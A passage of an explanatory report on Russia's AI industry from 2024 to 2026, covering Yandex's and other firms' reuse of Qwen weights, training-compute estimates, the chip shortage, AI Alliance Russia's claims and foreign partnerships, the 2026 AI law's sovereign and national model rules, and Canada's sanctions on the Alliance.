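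A year earlier, Alibaba had released Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which has the same total and active parameter counts as Alice AI Foundation. Yandex may have followed its design, but matching sizes do not show that it copied the weights. Researchers could check by comparing the two sets of weights, which are both public. Yandex planned to use Alice AI Foundation as the basis for a future reasoning model and for Alice's ability to carry out tasks, so it was not yet a finished replacement for the Qwen-based model.

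### T-Pro, Cotype and the Novaya Gazeta Europe tests

T-Bank and MTS have smaller model families, T-Pro and Cotype. In 2026 Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested these models along with GigaChat, Alice AI and the online retailer Wildberries' BerryLM. According to bne IntelliNews, the newspaper found that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen. It traced T-Pro 2.0 to Qwen3-32B and Cotype to Qwen-2.5-32B. GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks.

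The findings about Qwen are more convincing than the one about quality. Yandex's disclosure confirms the result for Alice AI. The strength of the evidence for T-Pro and Cotype depends largely on the test method, which bne IntelliNews does not describe. A close match between a model's weights and Qwen's would be strong evidence of copying, but a chatbot that calls itself Qwen may only have picked up the name from its training text. bne IntelliNews also does not give the number of questions or the scores, so it is unclear whether GigaChat's failures were typical. The tests also came before Alice AI Foundation and GigaChat 4.

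### What Yandex saved by starting from Qwen

A common rule estimates the computing needed to train a language model as

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can add a lot to the total computation.

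For Alice AI Foundation, the estimate is

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

Qwen's technical report (2025) gives Qwen3-235B 22 billion active parameters and about 36 trillion training tokens, so for that model the estimate is

6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Qwen3-235B therefore took about 15 times as much computing as Alice AI Foundation. A company with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about nine days to train Alice AI Foundation and about four and a half months to train Qwen3-235B. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for large training runs.

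Starting from Qwen saved Yandex about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming that Yandex would otherwise have repeated Alibaba's training run and that its "order of magnitude" means a factor of ten. That is about four months on those 1,000 chips, or enough to train Alice AI Foundation 13 times. The real saving may have been smaller, because Yandex could have trained on less text than Alibaba did.

When Yandex trained from scratch, it worked at a smaller scale, choosing a model with about a seventh of Qwen3-235B's active parameters and half its training text. Sberbank was more ambitious. Its GigaChat 3.5 Ultra needs about nine times as much computing per training token as Alice AI Foundation.

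### The shortage of chips

American export controls have prevented Russian companies from legally buying Nvidia's main AI chips since 2022. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, also stopped exports to Russia. The Wall Street Journal, using United Nations trade data, calculated that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level. Official trade data can miss smuggled goods, so the true fall was probably smaller.

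For several years companies made up part of the difference with grey imports, which reach Russia through intermediaries without the manufacturer's consent. Leonid Sokolov argues in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that Russia's claims of AI sovereignty depend on such hardware, citing the Delta Sprut XL, a Russian-made computer with smuggled AI chips. But bne IntelliNews, citing Novaya Gazeta Europe, reports that grey imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

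Companies that use AI models but don't train them can manage with weaker hardware. Kiselev reports that use of AI chips through Russian cloud services rose 507% in a year, and that the most common chip among surveyed companies was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card. The growth shows strong demand for AI in Russia, but the A4000 is a poor substitute for the chips that train large models.

Russian AI chips are years away. bne IntelliNews expects them from the designer Baikal in about 2029 or 2030. Chinese makers of AI chips serve domestic customers first. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media nevertheless reports, in *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*, that Herman Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat during President Putin's visit to China in May 2026. Vedyakhin, the Alliance's chairman, would not give details of the talks.

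Money and electricity are short too. bne IntelliNews puts Russian companies' combined budget for AI hardware at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, while four American companies plan at least $635 billion of capital spending in 2026. Not all of that is for AI hardware, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, which is still enormous. Power companies around Moscow, where most Russian AI developers work, are refusing to connect new data centres.

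According to Sputnik (2026), a report by the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum, argues that the shortage makes Chinese open weights attractive and that China's experience of running models on a mixture of chips could help Russian developers use their scarce hardware better.

### The Alliance's claims and its members' admissions

The Alliance gave a much more confident account in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It presented a complete national "stack", from language models to robots, and quoted Vedyakhin: "We are not playing catch-up; we are shaping our own architecture". In AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026), he called the members "the main foundation of Russia's sovereign AI" and gave Alice AI and T-Pro 2.1 as examples. The announcement does not mention Qwen, although Yandex had disclosed seven months earlier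 that it had used Qwen's weights.

The claim is partly right. GigaChat's weights appear to be Sberbank's own, and Alice AI Foundation, released two months later, may give Yandex an independent base. But the version of Alice AI that started from Qwen3-235B does not fit the claim, and the stack has no Russian chips for training large models. Vedyakhin also acknowledged the risk of depending on China. In AI Alliance Russia's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026), he presented a sovereign stack as the answer to possible limits on access to foreign models. Such limits could cut Russian companies off from newer versions of Qwen, though not from the copies they already had.

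Within weeks, senior people at the two leading members were saying Russia was behind. On 2 September Tigran Khudaverdyan, a member of Yandex's management board, warned that the country could fall "catastrophically" behind in AI, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026). At a cybersecurity conference later that month, Gref stressed how hard it was to develop Russian AI in current conditions, according to the business radio station BFM (2026). BFM also reports that Yandex's Alexander Krainov, who chairs the Alliance's Science Council, agreed and blamed unequal access to computing. At GigaConf 2026, an annual technology conference, Gref said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he expected a lag to persist. According to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026), he blamed limited computing capacity, saying that the developers who can run the most experiments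 in parallel are winning.

Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, was more optimistic in October. He told Vesti (2026), a state news outlet, that Russia was about six months behind China and perhaps twelve behind the United States. He said the lag was "not fatal" and let Russian developers spend less by learning from others. These estimates are executives' judgements, and companies that want more state support for computing have a reason to stress the shortage. But admitting a lag embarrasses companies that sell AI, so their admissions are more credible than the Alliance's claim that it is not playing catch-up.

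The gap may not have widened much in the previous year. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (September 2025) had already reported an industry estimate of a six-month gap, though it compared Russia with "global competitors", not only with China. If both figures are roughly right, Russian developers kept pace with the field despite the chip shortage, and reusing Chinese designs and weights was probably one of the main reasons.

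## The 2026 AI law, partners outside the West and Canada's sanctions, December 2024 to December 2026

From late 2024 the Alliance looked for foreign partners mainly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. It also helped shape Russia's first AI law, which President Putin signed in July 2026. The law favours Russian models but lets developers build some of them on foreign open weights, which suits Yandex and T-Bank. In February 2026 Canada imposed sanctions on the Alliance itself, apparently the first government to do so.

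### The AI Alliance Network

On 11 December 2024, AI associations from several countries signed an agreement at AI Journey to create the AI Alliance Network (the Network), with AI Alliance Russia as a member. Putin wanted it to unite national associations and development institutions from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and other interested states, according to The Jakarta Post's *Russia teams up with BRICS to create AI alliance* (2024), a Reuters report. Not every member is a national body, as the Chinese member that AI Alliance Russia names is the city of Shenzhen's AI association.

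Early counts of the alliance's members differ by one. TASS's *Russia's Alliance for Artificial Intelligence joins international AI-alliance*, citing Sberbank's press service, gives 18 associations from 15 countries, including Tunisia. Two days later, Capital Ethiopia's *Sber hosts first meeting of International AI Alliance* (2024) listed the same countries without Tunisia. In the Khaleej Times interview *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (2025), Alexander Vedyakhin counted 17 associations from 14 countries and said Tunisia was among the Arab states still negotiating. Sberbank had probably counted a Tunisian association that never finished joining.

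Eleven organisations from 11 countries joined in November 2025, bringing the total to 28 members from 21 countries. Members had previously come from 14 countries, so if nobody left, four of the newcomers must have come from countries that already had a member. One was Sai University in India.

*AI Alliance Network*, a profile on a website of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, describes the Network as an "informal voluntary network", so membership commits an organisation to little. The Russian side runs the Network. At the first meeting, held at Sberbank's headquarters, the members gave the secretariat to the Alliance and elected Andrey Neznamov, head of the Alliance's working group on international cooperation, as secretary general. Neznamov is also a managing director at Sberbank.

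The Network's main product is AI Horizons, a study of where AI research may go next. Its organisers held 21 group sessions and 32 interviews with researchers. The topics included AI agents, safety, how to explain models' decisions, and when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) might arrive. The organisers credit more than 270 scientists from 36 countries, including Italy, Spain and Portugal. They published the final report in Russian, English and Chinese.

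All of these figures seem to come from the organisers. The Jakarta Post's *The second AI Alliance Network Meeting highlights major wins, signals broader expansion* (2025) was produced with AI Journey, and Gulf News' *AI Alliance Network expands globally with launch of landmark report* (2025) is labelled partner content. Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future* (2025) has almost the same wording as the Gulf News piece. Vedyakhin spoke of nine sessions and over 200 scientists from 25 countries in the interview published ten days before the report's launch. The final totals may include other kinds of session and late contributors.

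At the first meeting, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said the Network would help develop datasets that reflected each country's culture, and invited members to discuss how to choose and fund joint research. In its first year, the Network produced contacts, meetings and one large report. Accounts of the second meeting, a year after the first, mention no shared dataset, research fund or product. Vedyakhin said that an international library of AI case studies, the BRICS+ AI Success Hub, was in preparation with a UNIDO programme.

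RDIF, a founder of the Alliance, announced a separate group called the BRICS+AI alliance at the same 2024 conference. Global Village Space's *Russia announces BRICS+AI alliance* reports that more than 20 companies from Russia, China, India, Brazil, Iran and the United Arab Emirates had joined. The group is for companies that want to develop AI together, while the Network is mostly for associations and research institutes.

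### Foreign signatories of the Code of Ethics

The Alliance also recruited foreign signatories to its AI Code of Ethics. According to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025), 33 organisations from 22 countries signed at the 2025 Global Digital Forum. Ten of the countries are in Africa and eight in Asia. The Alliance put the total at more than 900 signatories, over 80 of them foreign.

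A list of signatories that AI Alliance Russia published in June 2025 includes organizations with a clear role in AI, such as the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, the Serbian Artificial Intelligence Association and KORIKA, an Indonesian research and industry group. The University of Lisbon School of Law also signed. Other signatories have a less obvious connection to AI, including an events company and an association of electric-vehicle drivers. Several already had close ties to Russia, including Sberbank's subsidiary in Belarus, a group of Belarusian universities and the Ghana-Russia Center for Commerce and Relations.

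No developer of a leading language model is on the list. Since the Code has no penalties, a signature is better evidence of interest in Russian contacts than of a change in how an organisation uses AI. When the Code opened in 2021, a Kremlin official hoped it would help Russian developers enter foreign markets. The list gives them introductions in dozens of countries, but few of the signatories look like large customers.

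### How the AI law changed before its adoption

The Ministry of Digital Development published a broad draft AI law in March 2026. It would create two favoured categories, sovereign and national models, and require developers to make both entirely in Russia from Russian data, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). It would also provide for a register of "trusted" models, labels on AI-made content and liability for deepfakes.

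A presidential council on civil law objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. By June the drafters had cut the text to 13 articles and left out small models, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The draft also lost a ban on cross-border AI systems and its rules on trusted models, liability and copyright in works made by AI, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Labelling became optional for users. The lower house passed the new version on 8 July and the upper house on 17 July. Putin signed it on 26 July.

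The law covers only large foundation models, which it defines as general-purpose models that can serve as a basis for other software and have at least one billion parameters. That threshold is low for a language model. Even ruGPT-3.5, which Sberbank released in 2023, has 13 billion parameters. A shop's recommendation system or a factory's defect detector would usually fall outside the law because it does only one job.

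Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), another law firm's note, and Denuo set out the tests for the two categories:

| Test | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian company under Russian control | The same |
| Data centres | In Russia and owned by a Russian company | The same |
| Content | Complies with Russian law and "traditional values" | The same |
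| Development | The developer carries out every stage itself | The developer controls the essential characteristics, which the government will define |
| Components | The developer can reproduce the whole process, including training | May include foreign components, even other models, under an open licence |

Denuo adds that a sovereign model's developer must be able to reproduce its "matrix of initial coefficients", which most likely means the weights from which training started. This excludes models that began as Qwen, because Alibaba published Qwen's weights but not its training data, so no Russian company could reproduce those weights.

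The rules for national models changed most between March and July. Under the March draft, a company that built on Qwen could not have qualified for either category. Under the final law, it can obtain national status. That status brings state support and the right to train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent, provided that the company obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible.

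Both categories must pass a check against Russia's "traditional spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists such values, including patriotism, service to the fatherland and a strong family. *Sovereign Intelligence*, a critique by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, argues that Russia is turning AI into a tool for imposing state ideology. The check gives the state a means to do that, since a chatbot that contradicts official positions could lose its status and its access to public contracts. The check's strictness will depend on its procedure, which the law leaves to the government.

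The law takes effect in stages:

- **1 September 2026:** the general provisions.
- **1 March 2027:** the rules on sovereign and national models, copyright and labelling, and the government's power to decide where only those models are allowed.
- **1 September 2032:** the end of a transition period for existing systems.

The law does not ban foreign models. The lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko report in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026) that the explanatory note mentions compulsory use mainly for state information systems, but the government may choose a wider list. An organisation that already uses another model on 1 March 2027 can keep it until September 2032 if its data stays in Russia. Organisations that expect restrictions therefore have a reason to install the foreign models they want before March 2027.

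### Which models would qualify

GigaChat is the strongest candidate for sovereign status. The state holds half of Sberbank's shares plus one, and Sberbank says it trained the model's weights itself. However, part of the design comes from DeepSeek, which could be a problem because sovereign models may use only domestic components, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The government is unlikely to count a published design as a component, since that would exclude almost any modern language model, including GigaChat.

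The version of Alice AI that started from Qwen3-235B cannot be sovereign, but it could be national because Alibaba released those weights under an open licence. The same applies to T-Pro 2.0 if Novaya Gazeta Europe was right to trace it to Qwen3-32B. In July 2026 bne IntelliNews called GigaChat the only technically sovereign Russian model. Yandex released Alice AI Foundation two months later. If Yandex did train that model from random weights, it could also qualify as sovereign.

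Yandex may have more trouble with the ownership test. Pepeliaev Group describes control as more than 50% of the votes held by the Russian state, a regional or local authority, or a Russian citizen without foreign citizenship. None of the buyers in the 2024 sale took more than 35% of Yandex. The company would pass if officials combined the votes of its Russian shareholders, but the votes of managers with foreign citizenship might not count. It would be odd for the state to exclude one of Russia's two main AI developers on this ground, so the detailed rules will probably accommodate Yandex.

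None of these tests concerns who made the chips, so a model trained entirely on American hardware can legally qualify as sovereign. That status would not help its developer replace the hardware when it wears out.

### The Alliance's influence on the law

The Alliance says it played a key role in drafting the law by presenting a joint position for business. Vedyakhin said in AI Alliance Russia's July 2026 account that the heads of member companies also sat on a presidential AI "task force" and led its main working groups. This was probably the commission that Putin created in February 2026 (Business Magazine, *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development*, 2026). The members thus had access to the president's advisory body before the ministry published its draft.

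Vedyakhin did not say which changes the Alliance had asked for. The looser definition of a national model helped at least two Alliance members, Yandex and T-Bank, and the exemption of smaller models helped nearly every company that uses AI. Both changes fit his account of successful lobbying, but the civil-law council's objections also explain some of the cuts.

Natalya Kasperskaya heads InfoWatch, an early signatory of the Code of Ethics. According to bne IntelliNews, she said the law would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex and could lead to the collapse of the Russian AI industry. She also objected that it gave the government too much discretion, ignored security and gave citizens no right to refuse the use of AI or to be protected from automated decisions about them.

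Kasperskaya's charge of monopoly is too strong for the law as written. Any Russian-controlled company can build a national model on open weights and rent space in someone else's data centre. But the government could reserve some uses for sovereign models, and few Russian companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. For those uses Sberbank would have little competition, perhaps only from Yandex. Kasperskaya's company sells security products and would benefit from stricter security rules, but other accounts of the law support her point about citizens' rights. When the law passed, even the duties it imposes on developers carried no specific penalties.

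### Selling Russian models abroad

sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) lists the global competitiveness of Russian AI among the law's three aims, beside state support for research and technological independence. Putin had already spoken in December 2024 of demand for Russia's AI experience in Asia, Africa and Latin America, as TV BRICS reported.

Vedyakhin said in his Khaleej Times interview that Sberbank would adapt its products for these markets to each country's language, culture and law, and work through local companies and government agencies. GigaChat could already answer in Arabic. He also wanted BRICS countries to align their AI rules so that products could cross borders more easily. He said exports had high potential but named no foreign customer and gave no sales figures.

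Open weights suit a bank under sanctions because foreign users can download GigaChat without paying Sberbank. They run it on their own chips, so Sberbank does not have to use its scarce hardware to serve them. But Sberbank earns nothing directly from these users, and they can just as easily download Qwen or DeepSeek. Gref considers Chinese models more advanced. GigaChat's best chance is probably with customers who need good Russian or who want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese.

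Sberbank showed a more commercial product at AI Journey in November 2026. In *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, Chugueva (2026) describes an AI agent for the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro buying 100 tons of a reagent from an agent for India's Pharcos. The agents negotiated and completed the deal, worth about $320,000, on Sberbank's GigaNetwork platform. Because this was a demonstration with willing partners, it is evidence that the platform can handle a sale, but not that foreign companies want to pay to use it.

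The Alliance's members now find foreign contacts in countries such as China, India, Brazil, Serbia, Kenya and Egypt. Specialists from all six were among the more than 30 foreign experts who gave talks at the same conference. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, spoke there beside Putin, who also announced plans to update the national AI strategy through 2036.

### Cooperation with China

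China is the most important partner for the members' technology, but the Alliance's plans there are modest. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Vedyakhin said talks had reached the stage of concrete projects in three areas. AI Alliance Russia's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI* (2026) lists them as joint degrees for AI engineers, common approaches to accountability and security standards, and technology for cybersecurity and smart cities. The announcement names no Chinese university or company and gives no budget.

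The three do not include chips or language models, the two things Russian developers most need from China. Vedyakhin did discuss possible restrictions on access to Chinese models, and urged other teams to build on an open Russian model to save the cost of training their own. Yandex had chosen Qwen to save that same cost.

### Canada's sanctions on the Alliance

On 19 February 2026 Canada added the Alliance itself to its Russia sanctions list. Governments had previously sanctioned its members and their owners. Canada announced the full package of 53 organisations, 21 people and 100 ships on 24 February. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2026) also adds T-Bank and AFK Sistema, the main shareholder of MTS. It adds the Skolkovo Foundation, the Russian Academy of Sciences' AI research institute and a digital subsidiary of Rosatom, among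 others.

The measure freezes any assets the Alliance has in Canada. People in Canada, and Canadians anywhere, may not deal in its property, supply it with goods or provide it with financial services, as Baker McKenzie's *Canada Expands Russia Sanctions on Fourth Anniversary of the War in Ukraine* (2026) explains. For example, a Canadian company could not sponsor an Alliance event. An unpaid talk is less clear, because the government's summary forbids "providing services" in general, while the law firm's list includes only financial and related services. Anyone who knowingly breaches the rules can face up to five years in prison.

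Canada gave the same reasons for sanctioning all the AI organisations. According to its official statement, the Russian state closely directs the AI industry, and companies and research institutes help to speed up military innovation. The statement describes organisations "involved in AI" as part of a technology sector that strengthens Russia's conventional forces and its hybrid forces, which use methods such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

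The statement contains no allegation specific to the Alliance. The Alliance's own account of the AI law confirms that it connects the state with the largest AI companies, which matches Canada's description. But its known projects are civilian, such as school contests, benchmarks and industry clubs. Canada may have had unpublished evidence, but what it published supports a case against the Alliance as part of a system and does not show that the Alliance itself did military work.

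The listing probably does the Alliance little direct harm. Canada itself judged that most of the newly listed people and organisations had few links with the country. The listing could matter more to the Network, since foreign associations with Canadian members or funding now have to be careful when dealing with its secretariat.

Britain also announced sanctions on 24 February. *UK, Canada, and Australia Introduce New Sanctions Against Russia* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, describes the British sanctions as mainly targeting Russia's energy revenues and suppliers to its defence industry. In July 2026 the BlackSeaNews database still showed only Canada's measure against the Alliance, and the Alliance does not appear to have responded to it publicly.
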